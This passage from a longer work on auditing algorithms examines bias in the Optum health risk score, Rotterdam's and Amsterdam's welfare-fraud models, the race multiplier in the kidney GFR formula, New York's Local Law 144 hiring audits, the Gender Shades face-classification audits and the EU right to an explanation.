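Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores. The paper does not name the developer, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* identifies it as Optum, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

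The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis, but they knew more about the algorithm than ProPublica knew about COMPAS. They had its inputs, knew what its developer had trained it to predict, and had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and medical costs. Their main comparison needed only the scores and the health records, not the algorithm's weights.

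Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for automatic selection. At the cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the outcome the algorithm predicted, the cost of a patient's care the following year. Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore, on average, rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

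Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, even with insurance. Black patients may trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, so anyone who searched the model for it would have found nothing. It used inputs that a reader would expect in a health score, such as diagnoses, medications and past costs, so an examiner could have approved each one and still missed the problem.

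### Changing what the algorithm predicts

To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures come from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. No retrained model achieved such an increase, although people often quote the figures as the effect of choosing a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target separately by training three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

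| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it became less accurate depends on what the programme is for.

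Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the simulation picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share rose to 26.9%. Better predictions did more than professional judgement to correct the bias, as with the bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany.

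The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and training process the same but tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

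That figure comes from a joint test, not from hospitals using a revised product to select patients. When the study appeared in October 2019, the two sides were still working together and hoped to include the improvements in a later version. The researchers were not paid for this work.

The repair required knowing the model's target, but not interpreting its weights. A developer could disclose the target, a small piece of information, without publishing any code.

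### The data an outcome audit needs

An auditor first has to know which group each person belongs to. ProPublica used the sheriff's racial classifications, and the hospital had patients' self-reported race. The small lender in the earlier example does not record race, so an auditor would have to collect or estimate it. Broad labels can also hide differences within a group. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023) recommends that health datasets record detailed categories that patients choose.

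The auditor also needs to learn what happened to people after they were scored, which requires later records and careful matching. Because its scores dated from 2013 and 2014, ProPublica could look up later arrests in existing court records. When it checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records, it found errors in 3.75%. Decisions based on the score can also change the outcome. A defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again, and a patient in the programme may become healthier because of it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect from the programme.

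Choosing which outcome to compare is the hardest part. If Obermeyer and colleagues had compared only costs at equal scores, they would have found little wrong with the health algorithm. Northpointe defended COMPAS with the same kind of comparison, using arrests instead of costs. The researchers could use the hospital's laboratory tests to check whether cost was a fair measure of need, but Broward County has no comparable record of crimes that police never solved. The similar rearrest rates among Black and white defendants rated higher risk could therefore hide a bias like the one in the health score, and nobody can tell from ProPublica's data whether they do.

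Even with good data, an auditor who has only scores and outcomes may be unable to explain a gap. Obermeyer and colleagues write that most outside audits can document a disparity but leave people guessing at its cause. ProPublica's error rates could come from a formula that relies on age and past arrests, or from one that relies heavily on answers about work and money. A county that wanted to narrow the gap would need to know which formula it had, because dropping the questions about work would do little if the gap came from age.

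## Deployed systems studied with the model or formula in hand

ProPublica had to study COMPAS without its formula. Journalists later obtained the models behind similar welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. American laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that its developers had published, including its multiplier for Black patients.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and cannot re-examine all of them every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, first built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of the people to re-examine. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had investigators come into their homes. People could lose part or all of their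 benefits over small errors.

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to find a system it could examine. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the disclosure took nearly two years. The city first sent the training code, a list of the features with their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook, and later the trained model.

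The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. In the code behind the charts, the journalists found the actual records, without names, which the city had disclosed by accident. The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated but did not include the results of the investigations.

### Reading the feature list

The list has 315 features, including age and sex but not race, ethnicity or place of birth. A reader could therefore see at once that the model was able to treat a man and a woman differently. About 20 features concern language, such as whether someone has met the legal requirement to learn Dutch. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the story Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED, another 54 record caseworkers' opinions, for example of a person's ability to influence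 others. The model also used the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city.

This list gave readers good reason to suspect indirect discrimination, and some did. In April 2021, nearly two years before the journalists published, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who studied the model's categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before the city used it.

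Before the audit office reported, Rotterdam had asked its internal auditors to examine the model. According to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), a junior minister's answers to parliament, they thought the developers had considered carefully how to prevent bias, partly because the inputs contained no protected grounds "such as nationality". But sex, which Dutch equal-treatment law protects, was an input. The auditors also asked the city to be clearer about how it prevented bias.

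The city's public description contains a similar mistake. The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, in its automatic English translation, states that the model did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, and gives age as an example. But in the city's evaluation, age was the model's most important feature, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

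### Running the model

The feature list could not show how much sex or language affected a person's score, or even in which direction. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people through up to nine yes-or-no questions, and it combined the results into one score. After a question about sex, a tree could branch to questions about children for women and about language for men, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

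Reading the model could also mislead an examiner about what a feature meant. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, but the model recorded only whether a comment existed, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note saying the opposite.

Braun and colleagues ran the training records through the model and counted anyone in the top tenth of scores as high risk. Their simple comparison between groups used the records as they were. For the controlled comparison, they made two copies of the records that differed only in one characteristic. To test sex, for instance, they scored every person once as a man and once as a woman.

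People who had not met the Dutch-language requirement were almost twice as likely to be rated high risk as those who had. When the journalists changed only that feature, people who had not met the requirement were still more than 1.5 times as likely to be rated high risk as people who had met it 720 days earlier. When the journalists changed all the features that measured skill in Dutch, poor speakers were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk as good ones.

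In the actual records, the share of parents rated high risk was almost 1.7 times the average. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of people rated high risk was only 1.09 times the average. Most of the excess therefore came from other characteristics more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

For women, by contrast, other characteristics hid part of the model's penalty for being female. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but almost 0.02 higher when only sex changed. In artificial records that the journalists generated as a check, men were slightly more likely than women to be high risk until the journalists isolated the effect of sex. An auditor with only those scores would have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

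The journalists also built profiles of imaginary recipients. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where people above about 27,000 were likely to face investigation. They then turned him into "Sara", a single mother with money problems:

| Change | Places moved towards investigation |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
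| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 |

The changes put Sara at rank 28,717. "Yusef", an Arabic speaker who shares a flat in a migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubts he will find work, ended up at 28,746. These ranks are approximate, because the journalists did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from an average and a spread that the city supplied. The number of places each change moves a person also depends on the order of the changes, because the model's trees combine features.

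### What Rotterdam's model could not settle

The model was enough to establish different treatment by sex. Changing only a person's sex changed their score, whatever the true rate of rule-breaking among women and men. This may have been lawful, because Dutch authorities have wide legal leeway when they look for welfare fraud.

The journalists could not calculate false positive rates, because the city withheld the results of the investigations. They could not tell whether people who spoke Dutch poorly broke the rules more often, or whether the model wrongly flagged more of them. Even with those results, they would have had to account for how the city chose whom to investigate. Some investigations began with a random draw, others with an anonymous tip or a check on a whole category of people, such as the young men in one neighbourhood.

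Comparing the training records with the city's welfare population showed that the records included too few young people, a fault that nobody could have found by examining the model alone. A representative sample would have included about 880 people under 27, but the records included only 52. The model gave young people high scores after being trained on very few of them.

A rule that disadvantages people by origin needs a justification, and the model's accuracy was a weak one. In Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the performance figures for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure supports, but such a modest gain would still make it hard to justify using 20 language features.

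### How Rotterdam's model ended

Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council. By then the audit office had criticised the model, and the city's own tests had shown that some groups were overrepresented among high scorers. The city changed the selection of features four times but could not remove the bias. Van Schie and colleagues give a later date, writing that the city discontinued the model in 2023, after the journalists' investigation.

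Rotterdam then tried to build a better model. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) sets out a plan for an interpretable model, so that staff could explain people's scores to them. The developers would train it only on data about people the city had selected at random, to keep past hunches and tips from influencing it. The plan was a sensible response to two of the old model's faults. But the city had paused the work by June 2023 and later abandoned it, because it could not rule out that features such as language skills would introduce bias based on origin.

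### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. Its model, Smart Check, would screen new welfare applications and select which ones to send to investigators, a job caseworkers were doing at the time. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

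Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's choice of an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that works out a contribution for each feature and adds the contributions together. Unlike a weight in the small loan model, a contribution can follow a curve, so an extra €1,000 in assets may matter more at one level than at another. An examiner can plot and inspect each curve.

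Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A reader would find much less to object to in this list than in Rotterdam's.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

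The size of the bias depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

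Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The ratio of false positive rates was 1.7. The city's measure gives a smaller gap because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by the whole group, not just by those who didn't warrant investigation, and about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these figures did warrant it, compared with 47% of the Dutch. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse.

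### Reweighting the data

The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, of whom 40 warranted investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. The team would count each of the 40 Western applicants who warranted investigation as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83, so that each group totals 50. They would reverse these weights for the non-Western applicants. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts who needs investigating, and neither does a feature that is only a proxy for nationality.

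Amsterdam used this approach with its own figures, and the share of wrongly flagged people became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. Nobody had to interpret the model's curves to make this correction. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the table, grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also grew, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that equal treatment of migrants in general would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

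The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's bias.

### The pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives April to July.

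Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Raising the threshold could have prevented the excess flags. The change in bias is harder to explain, but a different mix of applicants in 2023 could have produced a different gap even though the model's curves were the same.

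Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80. A rate 22% higher among the women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even with no real difference between the sexes, a gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time. The pilot was too small to show either that the model was modestly biased or that it was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted another 12 months of testing.

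Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment on "almost all sensitive characteristics" as an advantage of the model, which was the finding before the pilot.

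### The welfare recipients' objection

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. The council's comments led the designers to use fewer features and to drop age, but after six months the council refused to participate further.

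In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. The council was disputing whether the city should score applicants at all, so a better bias test would not have answered its objection.

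The council's objection was about proportionality, which the city's technical tests did not address, although De Koning attributed the opposition to emotion and fear of another scandal. But ending the pilot left applicants with caseworkers whose decisions were also biased, by the city's own measurements. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

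### A race multiplier in plain sight

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. High creatinine suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, but muscular people also produce more of it.

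Andrew Levey and colleagues published the most widely used American formula in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2009. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

In the United States, adults not on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney when their GFR is 20 or lower. If the formula gave 18 before the multiplier was applied, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient's result became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which was too high. The multiplier delayed every Black patient whose result without it was between about 17.3 and 20. A Black patient whose GFR was falling by 2 a year would have started building up time about 16 months later than a white patient with the same blood tests.

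Levey's group had used a multiplier of 1.18 in its 1999 formula. It estimated the 2009 multiplier from data on 8,254 people with directly measured GFR. Among people of the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants' measured GFR was about 16% higher on average, which the researchers attributed to greater average muscle mass. Supporters of the multiplier also feared that without it, doctors might diagnose kidney disease in healthy Black patients, give them too little of a drug, or turn them away as kidney donors.

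Critics replied that race does not measure muscle. The multiplier applied one average to people of very different builds and ancestries, and the formula gave no rule for deciding who counted as Black. The kidney specialist Vanessa Grubbs and many medical students made this case, as did Nwamaka Eneanya and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2019. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already stopped using the multiplier in 2017.

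The multiplier lasted for more than 20 years even though it was no secret. Laboratory reports often printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. Doctors saw the difference in treatment every day and took it for a correction, much like the adjustments for age and sex. The multiplier did improve the average fit, but few people had counted how it affected patients near a threshold. A 2021 study of records from a Boston hospital network, by Salman Ahmed and colleagues, found that 64 of 2,069 Black patients would have had an estimated GFR of 20 or below without the multiplier. None of the 64 had been referred, evaluated or put on the waiting list for a transplant.

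### Removing the multiplier

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which in September 2021 recommended a new formula that does not use race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the formula, had compared the options in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using data from people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in each group.

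| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier would have made the estimates for Black patients less accurate. Refitting the whole formula spread the error over both groups. Under the old formula, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 had a result of about 18 before any multiplier. Under the new one, his result is about 19 whatever his race, so he qualifies for waiting time.

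The new formula is less fair than the old one, though, if fairness means equal accuracy, because the difference between the groups' median errors rose from 3.2 to 7.5. The task force preferred to treat patients with the same test results alike. It also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups.

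The new formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. By mid-March 2024, hospitals had done this for more than 14,300 people, adding an average of two years, according to figures the Associated Press reported.

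### Why only the kidney formula got a lasting repair

Researchers could check the kidney formula against direct measurements of kidney function, much as laboratory tests had exposed the fault in the hospital risk score. The Dutch cities had no comparable independent measure. Their models were trained on investigators' findings, and Amsterdam then relied on its investigators' judgement to decide which flags were wrong. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If investigators judged one group more harshly, both the model and the test of it would reflect that bias.

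An open formula also made the problem easier to pinpoint. Critics could point to a single multiplier and calculate its effect on any patient, whereas Rotterdam's critics had to run a 500-tree model thousands of times to learn how it scored women. But the multiplier had been public since 1999, and removing it took a campaign within medicine and two professional bodies with the authority to recommend a replacement. In Rotterdam, the city's audit office criticised the model without running profiles through it, and the city stopped using it within a year.

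Amsterdam used an interpretable model, tested it for bias and tried to correct the bias it found, but the correction did not hold up on new applicants. The designers had already removed the features that a reader would object to, so the model contained no objectionable multiplier that they could delete.

Hospitals could backdate waiting times because they had old blood results and a formula they could calculate by hand. Rotterdam retrained its model with new data every year, and only about 70% of the features in the 2017–2018 version remained in the last one. To find out which recipients it had investigated because of their sex or how well they spoke Dutch, the city would need each year's model and each recipient's records as they stood at the time.

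## What followed when disclosure was required or audits were published

Rotterdam released its model because journalists kept asking for it, but New York City requires disclosure by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish bias audit results every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers have to disclose results by group, but not code, weights or training data.

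### What New York employers have to publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to screen candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains with an example. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives men a ratio of 1 and women a ratio of 0.8, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply with the law by publishing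 that figure, though the employer could still be breaking other discrimination laws.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, although employers may use a very different cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 people might interview 16 men and 4 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.25.

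Audits have to cover race, ethnicity, sex and combinations of these, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and often omit Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants for this reason. They can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may include few or none of its own applicants. Nobody has to examine the model's logic or check whether rejected applicants could have done the job.

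### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies with identical software can decide differently. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null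 compliance".

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law therefore changed what some employers did, but employers that give up a tool leave the decision to people, and no law requires them to publish how biased their human reviewers are.

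The students found 13 distinct published reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine of the ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer has a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. Withholding it could cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, if the city counts one violation a day, while publishing a low ratio could give a claimant evidence for a much larger lawsuit. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were publishing selectively, but the published ratios may not be typical. The sample also came mainly from employers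 that recruit Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about lower-paid jobs.

### What the published audits showed

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the figure of nine ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. The reports that the students found had about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. All of the low ratios in the larger collection involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women.

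Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

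Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits may not have measured the tools' real effects at all. If an employer has too little data on real applicants, the auditor can use test data. The researchers found cases in which auditors filled in applicants' scores with random numbers. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

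Burrell warned that explanations of a model's decisions can give false reassurance, and published test results can too. A job seeker who reads "pass" cannot know that the auditor could classify only a minority of the applicants.

The audits also can't show whether hiring tools have become fairer since the law took effect. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart for 2024, and some of the 2024 reports used data from the same period as the 2023 ones. Reports seldom gave the tool's version number, so a change in a ratio could come from a new model, different applicants or a different choice of data. Employers and auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

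### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations.

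The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's complaints hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

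DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up its own process for finding violations or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

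Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it.

By late 2026 the city was taking a harder line. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although it gives more attention to pricing and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors, but audits that follow the rules would still leave out age and could still compare scores at the median.

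### Naming companies with high error rates

Researchers have had more success by testing products themselves and naming the companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published "Gender Shades", an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

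In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

| Product | Named in the first audit | Error in 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
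| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The error rates of the three named products fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The timing and the companies' own statements suggest that the audit prompted the repairs. Microsoft, for example, announced in June 2018 that it had improved its product's accuracy on darker skin, partly by expanding its training data.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group, because nobody had measured their products on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 60% then, its product would have improved by nearly as much as Face++ without any publicity. The companies also differed in more than whether they had been named, such as in how much they were already spending on their products. The comparison shows that the whole industry had not solved the problem by August 2018, but it can't show how much of each company's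 improvement came from the audit.

A better score on one set of photographs also doesn't guarantee the same improvement on other faces, because the named companies knew which test they had failed and could have concentrated on similar images.

The researchers needed only the products' answers, and the companies could reduce the errors without anyone explaining the old models' weights. The problem was also unusually easy to agree on, because each photograph had a label that the researchers could check, and a company could reduce errors for darker-skinned women without increasing them for anyone else. Employers have no comparable label that identifies the best candidate.

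The method also differed from New York's in who controlled the audit. Outsiders chose the test, applied it to every product and published all the results, whereas under Local Law 144 the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and can take down an unwelcome report. This difference may explain better than the subject matter does why the outsiders' publication led to repairs while publication under the New York law mostly produced documents, but comparing two cases cannot establish that.

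In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. The audits had given critics evidence, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the protests. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. But Raji and Buolamwini write in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) that it is still difficult to turn such audits into corporate accountability.

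### A right to an explanation in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a different kind of disclosure. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase requires in a case about an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

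The court ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that this review can take place in closed proceedings.

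The ruling deals with two of Burrell's forms of opacity. Companies can't use secrecy as a complete defence, and they can't satisfy the law by handing over code the customer can't read. But the customer learns about only one decision and has no right to see how the company treated other people.

### Can one explanation reveal a pattern?

In the small loan model, suppose 100 people from each group apply with the same credit record, and the lender refuses those who live in the north, 80 from group B and 20 from group A. All 100 refused applicants could get the same accurate explanation, that they would have got the loan in a ZIP code with a lower default rate. An applicant could object to this use of the ZIP code, but the explanation doesn't show that it leads to refusal four times as often for group B as for group A.

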